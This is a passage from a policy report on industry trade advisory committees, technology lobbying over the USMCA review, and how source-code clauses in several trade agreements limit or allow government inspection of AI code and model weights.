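| Trade association | 7 | International Intellectual Property Alliance; National Foreign Trade Council; Biotechnology Industry Organization; International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition; Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America; Recording Industry Association of America; Intellectual Property Owners Association |
| Company | 6 | Pfizer; Merck; Eli Lilly; Time Warner; Anheuser-Busch; John Wiley and Sons (also listed under the Association of American Publishers) |
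| Consultancy or law firm, no client named | 2 | The Gorlin Group; Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman |
| Union, consumer group or other public-interest body | 0 | |

Five of the advisory committee's fifteen members represented drug or biotechnology interests. No software company had a seat of its own. Several members had links to the Intellectual Property Committee, which campaigned for TRIPS. Pfizer, Merck and a predecessor of Time Warner had belonged to it, and the advisory committee's vice-chairman, Jacques Gorlin, had worked for it.

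*ITAC Members and Representatives on Intellectual Property Rights*, archived online in September 2008, still lists Gorlin as vice-chairman. By then the committee also had members from Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and the Global Health Council. *Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Information and Communications Technologies*, a membership list from the same archive, includes an IBM executive as chairman, one vice-chair from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and a member from the Software and Information Industry Association.

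These lists, from 2004 and 2008, are too old to show whether today's leading AI developers take part. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, but either company, or an association that represents them, may well have a seat in the current term. IBM now builds AI models, but its seat in 2008 is not evidence of its position on them.

### The fight over "fairly balanced"

Public-interest groups had been asking for seats on trade advisory committees since the 1990s. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent. The Commerce Department took this to mean balance among industries. Environmental and health groups argued that the requirement also covered people outside business who were affected by the advice.

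Environmental groups did well in court at first. In *Northwest Ecosystem Alliance v. USTR*, a case described by GAO, a federal court in Washington State ruled in 1999 that two committees on forest products had to include environmental representatives. The judge noted that the committees regularly advised on matters that affected the environment and took positions opposed to those of the groups. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal and appointed the new members.

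Getting an environmentalist onto the chemicals committee was harder. The government settled a similar lawsuit in 2001 by agreeing to make a good-faith effort to appoint one. Several committee members sued to prevent this and lost. In December 2002 the government turned down a Greenpeace official and gave the seat to Brian Mannix, a fellow at a research center who had often opposed regulation. A month later a judge found no evidence that Mannix had ever advocated for the environment and ordered the government to try again, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Court Orders Bush Administration to Add Environmental Representative* (2003). Public Citizen was one of the groups that sued, but its account quotes the ruling.

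In 2004 the argument turned to intellectual property. James Love of the Consumer Project on Technology told Scherer that the committee was unbalanced even as an industry body, because it had no generic drug makers, internet service providers or companies such as Google or IBM. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Essential Action objected to the results of the advice, saying that USTR negotiated agreements restricting compulsory licenses abroad while the United States often used them at home. The Commerce Department conceded some "confusion and ambiguity" about the law but maintained that it could fill a committee entirely with industry representatives.

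CPATH and several other health groups sued the US government in December 2005, challenging six of the sixteen industry committees. Intellectual Property Watch's *Public Health Groups Sue US Government For Lack Of Consultation* (2005) reports their complaint that only one of the sixteen had a public health member, a hospital physician.

The groups lost in August 2008, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *CPATH v. Office of the United States Trade Representative*. The court held that the law gave judges no usable standard for deciding whether the committees were balanced, Courthouse News reported. The Ninth Circuit covers the western states, including Washington State, so the ruling removed the basis for the earlier victories there. Before 2008, a group that wanted a public-interest seat on the digital committee could have borrowed the reasoning of the forest products case. Since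 then, it would have had to sue in another part of the country or persuade the government.

Persuasion has had some effect. The list archived the month after the ruling includes a seat for the Global Health Council, and a later notice on CPATH's website is titled *New ITAC Charters Call for Nominations from Unions and NGOs*. In 2002, by contrast, the Commerce Department had barred nongovernmental organizations from all but three of its committees. Industry lobbyists also benefited from a lawsuit. The government withdrew its ban on registered lobbyists serving on the committees after an appeals court revived a constitutional challenge to the ban, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Autor v. Pritzker*.

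### The case for industry advisers

Negotiators need to know which foreign rules obstruct American exports, and companies often know this better than officials. Of the 27 USTR negotiators GAO interviewed, 18 had received useful advice from the committees. One said a committee had helped develop the US position on what counts as an "international standard" under the World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers, and had helped win support for it abroad. This is a fairly clear example of advisers influencing a rule that could affect product regulation, though it depends on one negotiator's account.

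Defenders also argue that the system needs confidentiality, because a government that published its fallback positions would bargain badly. One committee chair told the auditors that business members would speak less openly in front of outsiders who might release sensitive information. More than 60% of the members who answered the survey opposed adding more people from outside business. However, participants said the forest products committees worked productively after environmentalists joined, which is some evidence against the chair's concern.

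Industries do disagree, and a further defense is that this prevents any single company from dictating the advice. An agriculture negotiator complained that committees often failed to narrow their members' differences. In another case, USTR proposed keeping a tariff on one industry's products for as long as possible, but the industry's committee wanted it removed sooner because many of its producers had become importers.

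However, disagreement among companies protects the public only if a proposal would hurt some of the advisers. Producers that import their materials pay for a tariff, so they argue against it. A source-code clause mainly hurts regulators and the people they protect. A bank or hospital that buys AI systems might want regulators to be able to inspect them, and could in principle apply for a seat. But the digital committee's charter covers the industries that make and sell digital products, and they have the most to gain from the clause.

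People outside business have seats elsewhere in the advisory system, but their position was weak when GAO reviewed it. The full labor committee did not meet between 1994 and 2002, although its steering group did. None of the labor members who answered the survey was satisfied with the government's response to their advice. A later GAO review, *International Trade* (2009), found that delays in renewing charters had hurt the labor committee in particular.

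### Canada's panel

In April 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a committee to advise on economic relations with the United States. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for growing technology companies, objected that the committee left out their sector at a time when technology was becoming a trade issue. *Ottawa adds defence-tech CEO to Canada-U.S. advisory committee* (Osman, 2026) reported that by its first meeting on April 27, the committee had added Eliot Pence, founder of the defense technology firm Dominion Dynamics.

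The addition may have been a response to the criticism, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. A defense contractor also may not share the priorities of companies that sell software or AI. US technology companies have a standing committee with a charter, so they don't have to win a place each time a prime minister or president sets up a panel. Canadian critics knew within days who was missing, which nobody could know about ITAC 6 without a list of its members.

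### What a seat proves

A membership list shows that a company's representative could attend closed meetings and ask to see confidential papers. Together with dated agendas, it can show that this person had a chance to comment on a clause before the text was final. These records cannot show whether the person read the draft or raised the clause, or whether officials had already decided to include it.

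The statute leaves USTR free to ignore the advice. USTR must tell the committees about significant departures from what they recommended, but 41% of the members who answered GAO's survey said officials did so less than half the time. Only 39% were satisfied with the government's response to their committee's advice. Several said that negotiators tended to bring them a finished text and ask, "Here is the agreement, what do you think?" Members wanted more influence, so they had some reason to understate what they had to an auditor, but negotiators partly confirmed their account, as seven of the 27 preferred to get their advice elsewhere.

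For the same reason, a company missing from the lists may still have had access. One of those seven negotiators found that the committees could not advise on regulatory issues that cut across industries, and went to trade associations or key companies instead. One major telecommunications company had declined to join any committee because it could already reach USTR in other ways.

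## What technology companies have asked trade negotiators for

A company without a seat on a trade advisory committee can still submit comments to USTR, which publishes most of them. Two of USTR's requests for comments have drawn answers about AI. Every autumn it asks for examples of foreign trade barriers, and its National Trade Estimate report lists the ones it considers significant the following spring. In September 2025 it also asked how well the USMCA was working, because the agreement required a joint review in July 2026.

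Trade associations wrote the detailed answers on source code described below. They write for their members as a group, so their comments do not show what each company wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked for the most.

### Model weights as a trade issue

In October 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) sent the US Trade Representative a list of 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries. According to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), its comments objected to "forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" and called this a threat to the supply of AI services across borders. An inspector who couldn't demand any of these would have to rely on documents and black-box tests.

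A year later, CCIA (2026) counted 778 barriers in 76 countries. The count rose partly because CCIA covered more countries and added three categories of barrier. On AI, its announcement highlighted copyright laws that limit training and did not mention source code or weights. That omission does not show that CCIA had dropped its objection, because the announcement summarized hundreds of complaints in a few paragraphs.

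CCIA (2025) was more specific in its November 2, 2025 comments on the USMCA, asking for an AI annex in which the three governments would "refrain from mandating disclosure of AI model weights" when deciding whether a company may market an AI application. The agreement's existing source-code clause does not mention weights. CCIA also wanted the annex to confirm that the digital trade chapter applies to AI. Both requests suggest that CCIA thought it somewhat unclear whether the clause already protects weights, though it may only have wanted to make explicit what it took for granted.

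CCIA's proposed annex would forbid Canada from requiring every developer to deposit its model weights with a regulator before launching a chatbot. The annex would probably not apply if Canada asked for the weights only after the chatbot had harmed someone, since the demand would not be a condition of marketing. CCIA's one-line summary of the proposal did not include an exception for regulatory access, but negotiators could add one when they drafted the text.

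In the same proposal, CCIA asked governments to avoid arbitrary thresholds of users or computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers. This request might affect more laws. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and its strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A Canadian law with similar thresholds would apply mainly to American companies, which could challenge it under such a rule even if the law required no access to code or weights.

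Some of CCIA's requests would help regulators. It asked the three governments to share the results of their AI tests where no standards exist yet, and to exchange good practices for identifying and reducing risks.

### What other groups asked for

In response to the same request for comments, other groups agreed with CCIA on keeping the source-code clause. They included the Business Software Alliance (BSA), in *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025); TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives; and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025), which has more than 1,200 member companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank rather than a trade association, took a similar position in *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* (2025).

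| Group | Existing source-code clause | New requests on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Keep | An annex that bars mandatory disclosure of weights as a condition of marketing, protects training on copyrighted material and limits the use of thresholds |
| BSA | Keep | Preferential US access to chips and other AI inputs; voluntary standards led by industry |
| TechNet | Keep | An annex that protects training on copyrighted material and commits governments to restraint in regulating |
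| CTA | Keep | Common AI rules, protection for training on copyrighted material and restraint in regulating |
| ITIF | Keep | A modernized digital chapter that covers emerging technologies |

BSA and TechNet did not mention model weights, but BSA described the existing ban as covering "source code, algorithms, or other trade secrets", which would include the weights of a closed model. The clause itself names only source code and algorithms expressed in that code. BSA may have been summarizing loosely, but if governments accepted its description, the clause would protect far more than its text does.

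The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group with members from many industries, also defended the clause, calling protections for algorithms and source code "critical to defend" (NFTC, 2025).

### Public Citizen's reading of the filings

Public Citizen, the campaign group that sued over the chemicals advisory committee, opposes source-code clauses. In its own comments, it listed the ban on source-code disclosure among the rules that limit what Congress and the states can do about large technology companies (Public Citizen, 2025). In December 2025 it published an analysis of the industry's comments, *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, which covers nine organizations: CCIA, BSA, CTA, ITIF, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Global Data Alliance, the Information Technology Industry Council, and the American chambers of commerce in Canada and Mexico.

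The comments by CCIA, BSA and CTA support much of this analysis. All three wanted to keep the digital trade chapter, as Public Citizen reports. CCIA and CTA also wanted protection for training on copyrighted material, a ban on digital services taxes, and limits on rules that single out the largest companies.

The analysis is less accurate on model weights. Public Citizen writes that CCIA wants to bar governments from "requesting information on" weights as a condition of market access, but CCIA wrote "mandating disclosure of". California already requires large developers to describe how they secure their unreleased weights, which is information about the weights but does not reveal them. Canada could copy that requirement under CCIA's wording but not under Public Citizen's paraphrase.

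Public Citizen also attributes the push against AI transparency to "industry groups" in general, but its only example is CCIA's request. BSA and CTA wanted to preserve the secrecy that the agreement already gives them. Their demand still concerns AI, because AI systems contain source code, but it is smaller than CCIA's.

### The letter from Warren and Schakowsky

On July 22, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, wrote to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, accusing technology lobbyists of using the USMCA review to escape oversight of AI (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They asked Greer to reject any wider secrecy rule and to remove the existing source-code clause from any revised agreement.

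The letter takes its evidence about the lobbying from Public Citizen's analysis and broadens the claim about weights further. Warren and Schakowsky write that lobbyists want to bar governments from requesting information on how model weights operate. They omit the condition about market access, which Public Citizen's paraphrase had kept. Read literally, their version would prevent a regulator from asking a company to explain its model's behavior after an accident, which is more than CCIA asked for.

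The letter's claim about the existing agreement is better supported. It cites the Congressional Research Service to show that the agreement bars governments from requiring source code outside an open investigation. A group of House members had made a similar complaint in a November 2025 filing, telling USTR that the clause undermines AI regulation and right-to-repair laws (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2025).

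Warren and Schakowsky also asked Greer six questions. They wanted to know which executives and lobbyists had met with officials to discuss source code or the review, when they had met, and what had resulted. Another question was whether the administration had agreed to secrecy provisions in return for donations to President Trump's campaign, his library or the White House ballroom. They offered no evidence of such an agreement.

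The letter's deadline for answers was August 5. Reuters reported on July 23 that neither USTR nor the trade groups had immediately responded to its request for comment. A full answer would be better evidence than the letter because it would link particular lobbyists to particular proposals.

### The industry's case for secrecy

Companies worry first about theft. Source code is easy to copy, and an agency that collects it might leak it to a local competitor or fail to protect it from hackers, who could search it for flaws to use against the software's users. Business associations made this argument to the White House in November 2023, after the United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023) warned that forced disclosure would "enable malicious cyberactivity".

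Companies also fear that governments will use inspection as a pretext for acquiring technology. The Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents Apple and Amazon Web Services, urged USTR in October 2025 to resist efforts "by China and others" to require source code, Reuters reported. The fear has a basis, since USTR concluded in a 2018 investigation that China had used joint-venture rules and licensing procedures to pressure American companies into transferring technology.

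China is not a party to the USMCA, so the agreement's clause cannot stop a Chinese agency from demanding code. The industry responds that the rule spreads. CCIA pointed out that other countries had since adopted similar clauses in agreements among themselves, which it took as a sign of growing consensus. American officials would also find it harder to object to Chinese demands if Canada and Mexico made similar ones.

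The security argument is stronger for weights than for ordinary code. Anyone who copies a closed model's weights gets the result of very expensive training. They can run the model without the developer's filters, or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI made a related point when a US agency asked about the open release of weights. It said it had first offered its GPT-3 models through an API because it could then adjust access if harmful uses appeared, which is impossible once outsiders have the weights. If regulators in 30 countries each kept a copy of a model, there would be 30 more places to steal it from.

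This is a good reason to control how regulators examine weights, but a weaker reason to prevent them from doing so. Illinois already lets companies require auditors to read sensitive documents on the premises. An inspector could similarly study a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy. CCIA's proposal does not distinguish between handing over the weights and letting an inspector work with them under supervision.

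Trade groups also cite foreign sales. CCIA told USTR that most of its members earn over half of their revenue abroad, and that American companies exported about $75 billion of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* lists "forced algorithm disclosure" and data localization (requirements to keep data inside a country) as obstacles to selling American AI.

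Finally, the industry denies that the rules prevent sensible regulation. CCIA wrote that no credible evidence had emerged that the rules would constrain reasonable laws in the United States. That statement does not cover laws in Canada and Mexico, whose regulators are most likely to want code from American companies. BSA stressed that the agreement has a public policy exception and lets each government decide what its essential security requires.

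### What the AI developers have said themselves

Google and Meta belong to CCIA, but membership does not prove either company asked for the provision on weights. Meta has published the weights of many of its models. CCIA also asked governments not to favor or penalize models for being open or closed, which looks like a position companies on both sides could accept.

OpenAI published its comment on open weights under its own name, but the comment concerned release to the public. A company can consider public release dangerous and still let a regulator examine the model privately. Microsoft's public position is harder to connect with trade rules. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website dated two days after Warren and Schakowsky's, praises the open-source pioneers who rejected tight control over code. A company can support publishing some models' weights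 without committing to open its other models to inspectors.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has backed a disclosure law. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. The law gives the state no general right to see model weights, so a developer could consistently support both SB 53 and CCIA's annex. Endorsing a transparency law is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept deeper inspection.

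### One position and several drafts

The associations all defend the existing clause. The closest thing to a joint statement is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter Digital Trade USTR Greer*, which reminds Greer that he championed rules against forced disclosure of source code during Trump's first term.

Some of the groups also seem to have shared text. TechNet and CTA both objected to "thresholds based on revenue and/or number of users" and wanted technology vendors to commit to "auditable trust and transparency". Companies that belong to several associations may have supplied the same language to each. However, these matches concern thresholds and cybersecurity, and the comments from BSA and TechNet contain no proposal like CCIA's on weights.

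The technology associations form a looser alliance than the Intellectual Property Committee, which worked from a single joint draft. They sent USTR separate lists of requests, in which AI was one topic alongside customs rules, streaming laws and submarine cables. But they have less need for a joint draft than the committee, which had to devise a new treaty. A source-code clause is already in force, and the associations mainly need governments not to change it.

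### What became of the requests

Comments to USTR show what a group wanted, and they take little effort to write. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* notes that the law required USTR to consult the public about the USMCA, so the consultation revealed little about what the administration would do. Opponents of the clause also submitted comments. USTR wrote in its summary that many comments came from "stakeholders on opposite sides of the same issue".

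USTR's 2024 trade barriers report omitted measures that force companies to disclose source code or algorithms, even though businesses had supported rules against such measures for years. In NFTC's *Joint Association Memo on 2024 NTE Digital Trade Barrier Report* (2024), business groups complained that USTR had dropped its concerns about at least 80 digital measures. CCIA (2026) welcomed the 2026 report's attention to digital services taxes, platform regulation and data localization, but did not list forced disclosure among the highlights.

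The USMCA review has also gone against the industry so far. CCIA had asked the government to renew the agreement for 16 years, the longest possible term, but on July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend it. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) explains that the agreement stays in force and that the three governments will now review it every year. The source-code clause therefore still binds all three countries, but it will expire with the agreement in 2036 unless they agree to an extension.

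The refusal seems to have had little to do with AI. Greer told Global News that the White House feared China could use Canada as a back door into the American market (*U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China*, 2026). Talks between the United States and Canada collapsed in August, and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs in September. By early December the two countries were negotiating again, and Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15 (Percival, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, 2026). Greer thought the summit might also produce an interim agreement with Mexico (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

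The main obstacles to a trade deal with Canada were cars, steel, aluminum and lumber, as Percival (2026) reported in *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*. An AI annex could still become part of a larger bargain. Opponents of the source-code clause can also ask for its removal at each annual review.

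## What source-code clauses forbid and what they allow

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which the trade associations want to keep and Warren and Schakowsky want to remove, has only two paragraphs. One contains the ban and the other contains the regulatory access exception. The official text is in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023). Readers can quickly check some of the public claims about the clause against that text, but even a close reading leaves other questions open, including whether the clause covers model weights.

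### Whose code, and what counts as a condition

Under the article, the United States, Mexico and Canada may not make a person or company from either of the other two countries hand over the source code of its software or give anyone access to that code. The ban applies when a government makes transfer or access "a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" in its territory of the software or of products that contain it, such as a car or an insulin pump.

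Protection depends on who owns the software. The French company Mistral has none because France is not a party to the agreement. It might gain some if an American subsidiary owned the code.

An inspector who reads code on the company's screen and takes nothing away still has "access" to it. Illinois lets companies insist that auditors read documents on the premises, but the ban would still cover a code inspection done that way. A company can show its code voluntarily, since the article covers only what governments "require".

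It is less clear what counts as a condition. A law that bans the sale of a chatbot until the government has a copy of its code plainly sets one. But if the law only fines companies that refuse to show their code when asked, a company could pay and keep selling, so the demand is not formally a condition of sale. Still, a duty on everyone who sells software works much like a condition, and a panel of arbitrators would probably ask what happens to a company that keeps refusing. If the regulator can eventually order the product off the market, access to the code has become a condition of its use.

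A chatbot's model usually runs on servers abroad, and the customer in Canada never receives a copy, so it is debatable whether anyone has imported or distributed the software. But the customer does use it in Canada, and the article probably applies because it also mentions "use".

The digital trade chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a public hospital in Ontario that buys an AI system can make access to the code a term of the contract. The chapter also excludes information that a government holds, along with measures for collecting it. If a government argued that code becomes information it holds as soon as an inspector collects it, a panel would almost certainly reject the argument, because it would leave Article 19.16 with nothing to prohibit.

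### Algorithms and model weights

The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result. The bank's lending program easily meets that definition. But Article 19.16 protects an algorithm only as "expressed in that source code", so a regulator could presumably still require the bank to explain its method in ordinary language.

The chapter does not define "source code", so a panel would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. In *Algorithms Off-limits?*, Irion (2022) takes that meaning from the Oxford English Dictionary, which describes source code as a program written in a language that a computer must translate before it can run the program. Irion argues that machine-generated code counts as source code, and that machine-learning algorithms are covered when expressed in code.

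Most weights are not code. In the bank's program, a programmer might type the three multipliers directly into the code, and then anyone who had the code would also have the weights. But a large language model's billions of weights are kept in separate files, which a fairly short program loads when it starts. Those files contain numbers and no instructions, so in the ordinary sense of the words they are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in source code.

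One argument for covering weights is based on the treaty's purpose. Governments introduced source-code clauses to stop other governments from extracting valuable technology, and the weights are the most valuable part of a closed model. Another argument is that a trained model follows a defined sequence of steps, and the weights determine what those steps produce. But negotiators chose two narrower terms when they could have protected "proprietary information". The reading that leaves weights out seems better, though a panel could reasonably disagree.

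CCIA proposed an annex that would stop governments from demanding weights as a condition of marketing. The proposal suggests that CCIA doubts the existing clause covers weights, but a trade association is not a party to the treaty, so its doubts have little legal force. How the three governments worded any change would matter more. If they added weights as a new obligation, this would imply that the old clause had not covered them. If they introduced the same words with "for greater certainty", the usual treaty phrase for a clarification, they would be declaring that the clause had always covered them. The choice would also matter to governments bound by similar clauses elsewhere.

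An annex would also need its own regulatory access exception, because the existing one covers only source code and algorithms. An article in Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, describes the annex in one place as a US proposal but elsewhere calls CCIA's submission industry advocacy. The second, more cautious description is better. As of October 18, 2026, ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by an association of trade compliance professionals, reported no formal proposal on weights from any of the three governments.

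### "Inspection" and "examination"

Critics often say that the USMCA lets regulators see code only after something has gone wrong. According to Policy Options, access comes "only after harm has occurred and a complaint has been filed". Warren and Schakowsky likewise say in their letter that governments cannot require code outside an open investigation.

The article allows a regulator to obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", without mentioning harm or complaints. Investigations and enforcement actions usually begin with a suspicion, but inspections and examinations often do not. Health inspectors visit restaurants that nobody has complained about, and bank examiners review healthy banks on a schedule. If "inspection" also required suspicion, it would add almost nothing to "investigation", and treaty lawyers generally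 avoid readings that make a word redundant. Policy Options compares the clause to a trade agreement that stopped Canada's health department from inspecting drug factories, but the exception expressly covers inspections.

The structure of the article also supports this reading. The ban covers only demands that are a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. A court that orders a company to produce code in a lawsuit isn't setting such a condition, so the ban hardly applies to the order. An exception for such orders alone would be nearly redundant, which suggests that the exception permits at least some demands that companies must meet to stay on the market. The argument isn't conclusive, because treaties often include sentences that only confirm what is already true.

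The word "specific" is the best support for the critics. It probably applies to the whole list, and it suggests a request about an identified product on an identified occasion rather than a standing demand for everyone's code. But an inspection can be specific without any suspicion of wrongdoing, such as a routine visit to one restaurant on a set date.

Suppose Canada required an inspection of every new chatbot's code before launch. Each inspection would concern one product, so each could be called specific. But if that were enough to satisfy the article, Canada could demand code from every foreign developer as a condition of sale, which is exactly what the ban prohibits. A panel would have to leave the ban some effect. It could allow regulators to choose particular systems and inspect their code, even before release and without suspicion, but forbid a law requiring code inspection for every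 product. This reading fits both paragraphs, although the article doesn't explicitly draw the line there.

Canada published an official explanation of the agreement in the Canada Gazette (2020). Its account of Article 19.16 repeats the list, including "inspection" and "examination", and adds no requirement of harm or suspicion. It also states that the chapter required no changes to Canadian legislation. The explanation does not bind the other governments, but it does not support the critics' reading.

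The exception more clearly limits who may receive the code. A court or regulator may require a company to make its code available, but only "to the regulatory body" and with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. Under a footnote, this disclosure does not harm the code's status as a trade secret. Irion recounts how American academics found the section of code Volkswagen had used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. In a similar case under the USMCA, a regulator could demand the code and presumably bring in academics as its own experts, but the exception would not give academics or private auditors a right to receive the code directly from the company.

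### When a government can break the rule

A government whose law conflicts with Article 19.16 can defend it under the agreement's exceptions, which are in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 32 Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023). For digital trade, the general exceptions include three paragraphs from the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty. These cover measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, life or health, and measures necessary to enforce laws that are otherwise consistent with the agreement, such as laws against fraud.

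In trade law, a measure must pass a strict test to count as "necessary." World Trade Organization tribunals have asked whether the government could reasonably have used an equally effective measure that restricted trade less. If Canada insisted on reading the code of a system that diagnoses cancer, the United States could reply that black-box testing would find the same errors. Canada would then have to explain why testing would miss some of them, perhaps because tests cover only a small share of the cases the system will encounter.

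Irion points out that the government has the burden of proof, and that the lack of agreed international standards for overseeing algorithms makes the outcome harder to predict. Irion also thinks a law aimed at high-risk systems would have a better chance than a broad one. More detailed standards would presumably help too, because a government could cite them to show that its demand was normal.

The security exception is much easier to use because it leaves most of the judgment to the government invoking it, which may apply any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. World Trade Organization panels have reviewed governments' use of an older security exception, but that one lists the circumstances in which it applies, and the USMCA's does not. A rule for AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon would fit the USMCA exception well,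 but a rule against bias in lending would be hard to present as essential to security.

In *The Code Canada Has Not Written*, the trade lawyer Barry Appleton suggests a way to use the security exception for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. He recommends that Canada frame the obligation as a security assessment of the whole system rather than as disclosure of source code. This is sensible drafting, but a rule that never requires code has little need for an exception from Article 19.16. The exception matters more if the assessors find that they need the code.

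### The Trans-Pacific text

The United States helped negotiate the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, then withdrew in 2017. The remaining eleven countries kept its source-code clause in the CPTPP. According to Irion, the clause's ban covers only "mass-market software" and products containing it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The ban would probably cover a chatbot with millions of users but not a lending model that a contractor built for one bank.

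The CPTPP clause has no exception giving regulators access to source code. It lets a government require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but as Irion notes, this does not include a right to see the code. A regulator that finds a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice can order a correction, but must check it without seeing the code. To demand the code, the regulator has to argue that its demand is not a condition of sale, or rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

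When the United States reused the Trans-Pacific digital chapter for the USMCA, it extended the source-code ban to all software and added algorithms, but it also gave regulators an exception that the earlier text lacked. Public Citizen argues that lobbyists cut back the Trans-Pacific exceptions in the USMCA, which is only partly right for source code.

### Britain's and the European Union's agreements with India

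Britain and India wrote a broader ban and a broader exception. Article 12.15, in the UK government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, prohibits each government from requiring access to source code owned by a person of the other country, whether or not access is a condition of import or sale. A regulator therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by backing its demand with a fine instead of a sales ban.

The exception in Article 12.15 is wider than the USMCA's. It omits the word "specific". It covers a demand made "in furtherance of or ensuing" an inspection or examination, so the demand may come before or after the inspection ends. It also allows code to be disclosed to a designated conformity assessment body, which checks whether a product meets legal requirements, often before the product goes on sale. A footnote confirms that the exception applies to requirements "designed to promote algorithmic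 accountability". Another states that the ban does not cover an algorithm expressed in prose.

In return, governments must give access only to the people who need the code to do the job. The article also exempts code that owners share under commercial contracts or open-source licenses. The summary on the UK government (2026) website says software owners "cannot be made to transfer or disclose source code" and omits all of these exceptions.

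The European Union and India concluded negotiations on January 27, 2026, but the European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026) warns that the text may change before signature. Article 9.9 of *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), from India's Department of Commerce, returns to a ban on making access to source code a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use. An exception lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies require code as a condition of almost all the same activities, including sale, for an investigation, inspection or examination, if they are enforcing a law with a legitimate public purpose. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those purposes. Other provisions allow access to the code of software used in critical infrastructure and, where competition requires it, targeted access to open up digital markets.

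Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, reads this article very differently, arguing that its exceptions are "reactive by design" and do not directly establish authority for testing before release or for routine audits. The article does not create that authority, but a trade agreement normally wouldn't. India would create it in its own law, and the exception would then protect it. The phrase "as a condition for import" also suggests that the exception was not meant to apply only after a product had caused harm.

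Kushe also objects that the agreement constrains India while the EU keeps strong powers under its AI Act. But the article binds both sides in the same terms. If the EU can demand code from an Indian developer under the exception, India can pass a similar law and demand it from a European one. Kushe's stronger point is that auditors often need logs of what a system did as well as its code, and the agreement does not require companies to keep them. India could require this by law, since the article does not restrict rules about logs.

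### What Cambodia promised

The reciprocal trade agreement that the United States and Cambodia signed on October 26, 2025, has a different kind of clause, which binds only Cambodia. Article 3.4, reproduced on the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* treaty page, prohibits Cambodia from making American companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business.

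The exception in Article 3.4 closely follows the USMCA's. It covers source code and algorithms expressed in that code, but not technology, production processes or other proprietary knowledge. Cambodia could use it to obtain a closed model's source code for a specific inspection before release, but not to obtain the weights or training records. This is odd, because the code is often the least informative part of the model.

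The gap could lead an American developer to take contradictory positions on whether weights are source code. In a dispute with Canada under the USMCA, it would want them to count as source code, because otherwise the ban would not protect them. In a dispute with Cambodia, it would want them not to count, because the ban would still cover them but the exception would not. Governments are responsible for treaty arguments, so the United States would have to decide whether it was willing to make both arguments.

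The main text of the Cambodian agreement has no general exceptions for health or public order, and no security exception that Cambodia can rely on. The agreement also has annexes, which are part of it.

### Four measures under five clauses

The table below shows how each clause applies to four measures. In every case, a government makes the measure a legal condition for a foreign developer to sell a closed chatbot to the public. Every new model must undergo the weights inspection on the developer's computers before release. As in Illinois, the developer hires a private auditor for the yearly audit, but here the auditor must read the source code. The table leaves out the general and security exceptions, which might allow a measure marked as barred.

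| Agreement | Published safety framework | Testing before release through an interface | Government inspection of weights | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Allowed: a description is not code | Allowed: testers use the model without seeing code | Arguable: weights may not be source code; if they are, inspecting every model may not be "specific" | Barred: the exception lets only a regulatory body receive code |
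| CPTPP | Allowed: a description is not code | Allowed: testers use the model without seeing code | Arguable: allowed only if weights are not source code, as there is no exception for inspections | Barred: there is no exception for auditors or regulators |
| UK–India | Allowed: the ban does not cover algorithms in prose | Allowed: testers use the model without seeing code | Allowed: even if weights are source code, the exception covers inspections | Arguable: the auditor would have to be a designated conformity assessment body |
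| EU–India | Allowed: a description is not code | Allowed: testers use the model without seeing code | Allowed: inspection may be a condition of sale | Arguable: the auditor would need powers delegated by the government |
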